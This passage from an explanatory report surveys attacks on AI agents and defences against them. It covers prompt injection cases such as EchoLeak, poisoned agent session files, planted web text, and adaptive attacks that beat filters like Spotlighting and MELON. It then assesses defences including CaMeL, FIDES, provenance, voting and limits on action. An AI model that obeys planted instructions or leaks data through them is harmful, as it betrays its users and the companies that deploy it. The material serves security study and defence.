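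### Check Point's fivefold rise

Security companies can also count the suspicious text that reaches their customers' AI systems. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) says that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. The long ones were approaching 1% in May, probably as a share of long prompts only. The report describes the figure as a share of everything the company observed, but its chart plots separate median detection rates for short and long prompts.

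Check Point Research links the rise to indirect prompt injection because of the prompts' length. A long prompt is more likely to contain a web page, a document or a tool's output, where an outsider can plant text. The company calls the pattern "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat, which is a weaker claim than saying it traced the detections to planted text.

A detection may also be a false alarm. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 long prompts contain an attack, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless prompts. It will flag about 590 prompts, or 0.59% of the total, and about 500 of those will be harmless. A change in the detector, the customers or the documents they process could cause a fivefold rise, although a steady rate of false alarms would not. The detector will also miss some attacks, as commercial detectors did in the tests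 on server logs.

### Documented cases

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the best-known cases involving a widely used product. The security company Aim Security demonstrated the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into a web address. The employee's browser would load that address without a click, which would send the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists EchoLeak alongside later vulnerabilities in Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot.

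Attackers have gone further with coding agents. Check Point Research found two flaws in Claude Code that an attacker could exploit through a project's settings files. One let an attacker run a command as soon as the agent opened the project. The other let an attacker route the developer's session through their own server and capture access keys. Anthropic fixed both. Months later, a worm used the same general approach in real attacks, installing itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools to remain on each infected machine.

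Another worm, GlassWorm, copied itself into MCP packages, the add-ons that connect agents to outside services, in more than 150 code repositories. It hid its code using invisible characters and used an AI tool to write ordinary-looking descriptions of its changes. The repository count measures how far the worm spread, not how many people lost data. Both worms are borderline representation attacks because they ran as conventional malicious software, and GlassWorm's disguise was aimed at people reviewing the code.

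In a confirmed breach of several Mexican government agencies, the attacker pasted hacking instructions into the file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session, and every later session followed them. Check Point Research reports that criminals now sell ready-made files of this kind. The breach shows that one altered file can control an agent for many sessions. It is a borderline case of a representation attack, however, because the agent belonged to the attacker and the agencies suffered an otherwise conventional intrusion.

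Reported attacks on other people's agents have usually had less effect. BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques* describes the first known malware to contain text asking AI security tools to classify it as harmless, but the text did not work. Check Point Research also cites ten confirmed cases of planted web text intended for fraud, data destruction or the theft of access keys, though intent does not show that any loss occurred. The testing tool whose maintainer told coding agents to delete code is a clearer example of an attack in use, because not every agent detected the instruction and stopped.

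### Why successful attacks may go uncounted

Pustozerova and colleagues, who gathered the views of 23 experts, note that the academic literature on attacks against AI is large but documented incidents are relatively few. One explanation is that the attacks are rare. They cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and other methods that are cheaper and more reliable. But that research dates from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer companies had given agents access to their email, code and servers.

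Reporting schemes also leave out some relevant events and details. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an event as an AI incident only if it caused harm, which would exclude EchoLeak. Conventional security reports describe a flaw and the software that contains it, but someone investigating an agent also needs the sequence of steps that led to the harm, including what the agent read, which tools it called, what it stored in memory and which other agents it gave work to. Pustozerova and colleagues say that no security reporting standard for agents exists yet.

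The logs needed for such a report may no longer exist either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. A company that keeps them only that long may delete the record of where a false memory came from before the agent acts on it. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs to include memory changes or tool calls. Its duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that maintains an online shop probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

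Even a complete log won't help if nobody suspects an attack. An assistant that recommends an inferior product, or a maintenance agent that changes the wrong setting, seems to have made an ordinary mistake. Some models in the LogJack tests issued dangerous commands even without an attack, so an owner who saw such a command would have little reason to look for an attacker.

Outsiders can detect GPS spoofing from the positions that ships broadcast, but they can't search agents' logs and memories for similar patterns because companies don't publish them. The number of confirmed incidents therefore probably understates how often attacks on agents succeed, while counts of planted text and detections include many attempts that had no effect.

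### Context bombs

Defenders have begun to use the same methods against attackers' agents. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network has to learn about it from files and services that the company controls. Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders, calls its traps context bombs. The first version, in July 2026, planted short strings meant to trigger the attacking model's safety training and make it refuse to continue. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the share of attacks that gained administrator access fell from 57% to 5%.

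Tracebit tested a wider range of traps in October. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), it reports giving agents built on seven models a low-level account in a simulated company's cloud systems and two hours to attack them. The agents could pursue nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. In the baseline runs, the systems contained only canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when touched. In the other runs, the researchers added either one of nine kinds of context bomb or all nine. They completed 773 runs, about ten for each model in each condition.

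One trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs but in only two of 40 with the report, because some agents believed it and left the real targets alone. Other traps wasted the attacker's time. Encrypted files for the agent to crack raised the average time the model GLM took to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to 31. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes a run in which GLM encountered 825 pages built from the same six fragments, much like the circular references in the Maze attack.

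The table compares the baseline with all nine traps together.

| Measure | Canaries only | With all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached any objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Cost of using the model, per objective reached (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91%, measured by the average number of objectives achieved per run. The share of runs in which the attacker achieved at least one objective fell from 99% to 19%, a reduction of about 81%. The 81% figure is more relevant for a company with one especially valuable database.

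The average also doesn't show how widely the models differed. Four models reached no objective in 40 runs against the combined traps, while GLM succeeded in two of ten, Claude Opus in three and OpenAI's Astra in eight. The combined traps slowed Astra from 9 minutes to 81, but with the fake report alone it reached its objectives sooner than it did without any traps. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects its research to end up in future models' training data.

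The test design was careful in some respects. Each run began in a fresh copy of the environment, a precaution adopted after earlier agents had found access left behind by previous runs. Tracebit's account of the test range also describes early tests in which agents recognized that the cloud systems were fake, or completed attacks that the scoring software did not detect. But with only ten runs per model, the margins of error are wide. Astra's true success rate against the combined traps could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the result, and these laboratory figures don't show how often context bombs have stopped a real intruder.

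The traps could also cause trouble for their owner. If the shop's maintenance agent found a fake report that labelled the main database a decoy, it might stop maintaining the database. The company would have to keep the report away from its own agents, or tell them about it somewhere an intruder's agent couldn't read.

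## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No defence stops every kind of representation attack. Training and filters catch many false instructions but few false facts. Software that restricts what outside text can influence gives stronger protection, although the strictest versions stop the agent from finishing much of its ordinary work. The best protection against a false fact is usually a second source that the attacker can't tamper with.

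The table shows how each kind of defence deals with the three effects of a false entry.

| Defence | False instructions | Forged labels of origin | False facts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Stop most crude attacks, fewer tailored ones | Weak | Weak | False alarms and delay |
| Data flow tracking | Strong, if the policy covers the action | Strong, if software assigns the labels | Helps only where the policy rejects the source | Unfinished tasks |
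| Provenance and signatures | Weak alone | Strong | None | Record-keeping |
| Corroboration | Limits the influence of each source | Limits the influence of each source | Strong while genuine sources outnumber false ones | Extra computation; a true update can lose the vote |
| Limits on action | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | A less capable agent |
| Recovery | Repairs some damage | Repairs some damage | Repairs some damage | Storage and lost work |

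### Training and filters

A developer can train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside text, or add a filter that screens the text before the model reads it. Neither requires a new agent design, and both do well against attacks that resemble the examples used to build them. But an attacker who can test a defence can keep changing the wording until an attack gets through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, using adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. In the automated attacks, a program proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended model and used the best to write the next round. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

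The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The table covers the main defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers that separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
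| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Many of the new attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the agent is still working towards that request. Attackers defeated MELON with an instruction that told the model to behave normally if it had been asked only for a summary.

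These are worst-case results. The attackers had ample computing power, and in the tests of classifiers they could see the confidence scores, which a company need not reveal. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested an attacker with much less information. Their program adapted its injections using only how often they succeeded, and it had a small number of attempts. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy derived from the user's request, remained effective against the adapted attacks.

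Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request left the choice of action to whatever the agent read ("do what the operations manual recommends") than when it named the action ("restart the checkout service"). Much of the work people give to maintenance agents is of the first kind.

Newer models resist old attacks so well that those attacks are no longer useful for comparing defences. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected attacks from an earlier benchmark worked on a recent model, even without an added defence. Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. A research filter called PromptArmor reduced that to 7.5% while the agent completed 90% of its tasks, but MELON and a model trained with SecAlign did no better than the undefended model. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 40 cases, so PromptArmor may have prevented only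 four attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Rewriting outside text before the agent reads it is an alternative to detection that needs few resources. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested several defences on 45 tasks, using injections written to match the style of a financial report, contract or other document. Paraphrasing kept the attack success rate near zero on all three models, while the results for Spotlighting varied widely between models. Paraphrasing can make a planted instruction ineffective, but a faithful paraphrase preserves any false facts in the text.

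Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested false claims directly in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one of their 90 cases, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorizes $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer argues for $1,074.99. In one version of that evidence, the buyer simply asks for the higher amount. In others, the buyer cites an invented refund policy, warns of a penalty for paying less, or states that the higher amount is the authorized total.

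A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, averaged over five models. False claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time, and false explanations of what a figure meant 9.5%. The difference remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to avoid detection. Filters also did little against agent data injection, where the planted text contains no command.

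### CaMeL

A different approach accepts that outside text may mislead the model and limits what the text can affect. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from Google DeepMind, does this by separating the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design with a task that takes three steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program, simplified here:

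`messages = read_channel("general")`

`address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)`

`send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")`

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and labels each one with its source and who is allowed to read it. It then passes them to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can return only an email address. The address inherits the labels of the messages it came from. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

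Suppose a stranger posts a message telling agents to delete the channel. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot delete anything. The planning model never receives the post, and the program contains no deletion step, so the channel is not deleted.

The stranger could instead post a false address for Bob. The quarantined model might extract it, and the program would then send the message to the stranger. A policy can prevent this by requiring every recipient's address to come from a trusted source. But it would also block Bob's real address if the agent found it in the channel, so the company would have to keep addresses in a directory that only its staff can edit, or ask the user to confirm each one.

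The policy check normally happens when the program reaches the call, by which time the agent may have done a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. For example, their software can verify that no path through a security agent's plan isolates a machine without approval. If a path does, the software can request a corrected version from the planning model.

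CaMeL also needs an exact description of the format of each tool's output, because the planning model writes the code that handles the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found that standard tool descriptions lacked this information, so it had to be added by hand. The paper describes this as a modest task that a company does once for each set of tools.

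The larger drawback is that agents can leave more tasks unfinished. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks, compared with 90% for PromptArmor. If the test had 40 cases, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. PromptArmor seems to offer the better trade-off on those figures, but the attacks were not adapted to it, and adaptive attacks have defeated similar filters. CaMeL relies on separating the two models, which does not require recognizing an attack.

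### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, is less rigid, because its planning model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is only as trustworthy as the worse one:

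T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". For confidentiality, only people who are allowed to read both originals may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

One policy allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced it is labelled trusted (T). By itself, this policy would stop an agent from doing much after it read one outside email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the model's context stays trusted.

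Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in a variable.
2. An isolated model with no tools reads the variable and answers one question, whether there is a meeting request. The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model sees the answer. One word from a list of two is very unlikely to carry an instruction.
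4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable, still without having read the emails.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They left out the restriction to fixed answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks needed. The table shows the number of successful injections and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

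| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped every attack with or without the variables. The variables let FIDES complete more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, except in travel. Without the policies, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because nothing prevented the planning model from opening a variable and reading the text. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, the completion rate in travel rose from 41% to 68%.

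The test made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. A company has to work out which fields a stranger can write to, and missing one could let an attack through. The test also used a fixed attack.

FIDES can use far more tokens than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both defences to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planning model again at every step.

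### How well data flow tracking holds up

Few adaptive tests of these designs exist. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on one defence that runs outside the model succeeded 2.6% of the time, no higher than the 4.2% for a fixed attack. The test was preliminary, with a sample of three, and did not cover CaMeL.

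A sound design can also fail in a particular implementation. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach and Progent to command-line agents and tested each on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither reduced the attacks' success by a distinguishable amount, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Such controls are hard to apply to a command line because one general tool can do almost anything, so a policy has to judge the command inside the call.

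Even a perfect implementation leaves an attacker some influence. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent summarizes three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in one email can make the isolated model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends. A policy could prevent this only by requiring the message's content to be trusted as well as its recipient, which would stop the agent from ever sending a summary of outside email.

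In the refund dispute, Zhang and colleagues found that a tool-use policy barely helped. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with the policy and 17.0% without a defence. The agent needed the refund tool anyway, and the attack changed only the amount. A policy that accepted the amount only from the order record, which is more reliable than the buyer's word, would block the false figure.

Sometimes there is no better source. If the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, the buyer is the right person to answer, but may lie. Zhang and colleagues call such a lie misinformation, and detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence. The shop's operations manual poses the same problem. If the software labels the manual as trusted, the agent will follow a false memory limit entered by a dishonest employee, but labelling it as untrusted prevents the agent from using it to change any setting.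 AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' words from logs, avoids this choice only because a maintenance agent seldom needs those words.

### Provenance and signatures

Data flow tracking needs correct labels, so the agent's software must keep its own reliable record of each piece of data's provenance (where it came from and what has been done to it), rather than rely on the text itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment with a simple provenance check that relied on statements of origin inside a tool's output. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem, and the same link would expose the forged tool results that misled coding agents.

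The system must also preserve labels when the agent rewrites its notes. If an agent summarizes 30 steps and one of them involved a web page, a cautious system must treat the whole summary as untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted steps separately. For long-term memory, they cite a study in which agents took unauthorized actions after notes lost their sources, and storing an authority label with each note eliminated those actions. However, a model assigned the labels, so an attacker could try to mislead that model too.

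A company can also refuse any tool or document that lacks a valid digital signature, which stops an attacker from replacing a tool with an altered copy. But Truong-Le and colleagues note that a signed tool can still be harmful. For example, it may fetch its harmful part from a remote server that the signature doesn't cover.

Neither labels nor signatures test whether a claim is true, but provenance can show whether two matching claims really come from two sources.

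### Corroboration

An agent can compare several sources and reject a claim that most of them contradict. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can lead it to disregard the others, for example by including a claim that they are outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question separately from each passage and then combining the answers.

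With multiple-choice questions, the answers are simply votes. Suppose the software retrieves k passages, and an attacker controls k′ of them. Among the genuine passages, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the second. The attacker can't change the result if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

because even k′ extra votes for the second answer would leave it behind.

Suppose that three of ten passages are false. Of the seven genuine ones, five support the correct answer, one supports a wrong answer and one doesn't address the question. The correct answer leads by four votes, which is more than the number of false passages, so it still wins by five votes to four if all three back the wrong answer. With five false passages, the correct answer can at best tie, and RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds. With six, the false answer wins by at least six votes to four.

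Three false passages can also win the vote when few of the genuine ones answer the question. If only two of the seven do and the other five are irrelevant, the attacker wins by three votes to two.

Free-form answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" differ as text. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, discards those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. A false passage that repeats "Fuji" 50 times adds only one to the count for that keyword.

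Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them false. When there was no attack, the smaller Mistral model answered 71% of short questions about recent news correctly with RobustRAG and 69% with ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the false passage contained. Actual attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against ordinary retrieval, depending on the model, task and attack, and at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

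The models date from 2023, but their age matters less than the voting rule's assumptions, because the rule is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the model. The guarantee covers only the false passages that the software retrieves, so an attacker who plants five texts for one question, as in PoisonedRAG, can overcome a vote among ten passages. RobustRAG also doesn't handle questions that require combining facts from several passages, because the model processes each passage separately.

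Ten web pages that copied the same press release should count as one source, because counting them separately would give any falsehood in it ten votes. A vote can also reject the truth, for example if the database's memory limit changed yesterday and only one of the manual's pages has the new figure. Comparing sensor readings likewise helps only if the attacker can't falsify most of them together.

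### Limits on action

If a false fact passes every check, the remaining protection is to limit what the deceived agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Broad permissions leave gaps even inside a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email and can therefore still leak data in a plausible message.

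*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter limit to an agent that responds to security alerts. The model can only choose from six actions: block an internet address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user's account or run a script the company has prepared. It also supplies the target, such as the address to block, but it can't write commands.

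Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list, that the target has the right form, and that the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no suspicious characters. AIOpsDoom used text planted in a log to make an agent install software from an attacker's server. Planted text can't make this agent do that unless the company has prepared a script for it.

The researchers tested the list with 54 simulated alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one, it chose the right action but the wrong target, which the software would have rejected because it wasn't formatted as a program's number. In the other four, it proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a stolen account. The system required human approval for every action and carried out none of them.

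Koutidis and colleagues count those four cases as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list, but the intruder's account would have stayed active. The format of an address also doesn't show who it belongs to, so if a false log entry led the model to block the online shop's payment provider, the command would pass all three checks and customers could no longer pay.

The system's best-known result comes from a separate part, a proxy that filters the model's inputs and outputs. The model alone detected 25.0% of 200 adversarial log entries, and the proxy raised this to 94.5%. It wrongly flagged one of 1,000 harmless entries. These figures don't measure how well the closed list of actions works, and they probably overstate the protection against false diagnoses. The 200 entries came from public collections of jailbreak prompts, some disguised by encoding or lookalike letters,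 and few would resemble an ordinary fault report. The entries also weren't adapted to the proxy.

The proxy also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each harmless request requires three calls to a language model. Placing a smaller model in front reduced the median to 0.18 seconds but lowered detection to 58.0%. A delay of 14 seconds is acceptable for a repair that a person has to approve, but not for a login decision.

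A closed list suits work with a few standard responses. It excludes repairs such as updating software or restoring an earlier configuration, unless the company adds them or a person approves each one. Kim and colleagues describe the same trade-off throughout an agent's design, with each increase in flexibility giving an attacker more opportunities. It applies to decisions ranging from the choice of tools to whether the developer or the model decides the order of steps.

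Making actions reversible limits the damage without removing as many abilities. An agent can save a copy of the system before changing anything, or hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until they pass another check. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which such a queue reduced irreversible mistakes and saved copies restored files that rewinding the agent's conversation had not restored. However, a queue adds delay, and restoring a saved copy cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

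### Recovery

Recovery begins with finding the false entry, but an ordinary list of tool calls shows what the agent did, not which note or log line prompted it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of multi-agent failures on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases.

They propose a record of every transfer of information, such as a log line entering the context or a note entering memory. Each record has an identifier for the source, a label of trust and a hash that also depends on the previous record:

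hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the fingerprint function, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous record's fingerprint. Changing an old record changes its fingerprint, so the next record's stored fingerprint no longer matches the recomputed one. The agent must not be able to write to this store. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker might still flood the store with events or lead the agent to act through an unrecorded channel.

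In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the identifier, rank, source and hash of every passage an agent retrieves from a knowledge base. An investigator could then find every decision that a false page influenced. The records could also reveal a passage that keeps appearing in unrelated searches, as planted vectors do in a black-hole attack. However, they take up storage and create another collection of private data to protect.

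A falsehood is easiest to remove from a knowledge base, where the owner can delete the text and its vectors. Restoring an earlier copy of an agent's memory removes the false note and any later notes based on it, but also removes everything true the agent has learned since that copy was made. Deleting only the affected notes preserves the rest but requires a record of which notes were based on which.

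Deleting contradicted memory entries works better than adding corrections. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which, after earlier facts were reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the answers accurate. The software must also clear any stored results on the model's server that still reflect the deleted text.

The developer can replace poisoned weights with a version from before the poisoning, if one exists, or remove the bad data and train again, which is expensive. Fine-tuning on clean data costs less but is less reliable.

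### How much researchers have tested

*Agents of Chaos*, the review by Truong-Le and colleagues, indicates how much evidence supports these defences. The researchers extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards from 98 sources, and listed 660 pairings in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of the pairings (42.1%) had been directly tested. The table shows how the researchers rated the protection.

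| Result | Pairings | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection | 32 | 4.8% |
| Partial protection | 107 | 16.2% |
| Limited protection | 139 | 21.1% |
| Not tested | 382 | 57.9% |

A strong rating means few attacks succeeded in the test. The test need not have included an adaptive attacker, so some of the 32 might fail against one, as the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* did. Some of the safeguards in the untested pairings may work well.

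Researchers have concentrated on preventing attacks. The review classifies 247 safeguards as prevention, 141 as detection, 48 as containing the damage, 14 as correcting a corrupted system and two as helping an organization recover. These numbers are approximate, since the two people who first classified the safeguards agreed on the type for only 69% of those they both reviewed. The recovery figure also reflects what researchers choose to write about, since companies already know how to keep backups and cancel stolen keys. However, these methods were not designed to find a false belief that an agent has copied into its own notes.
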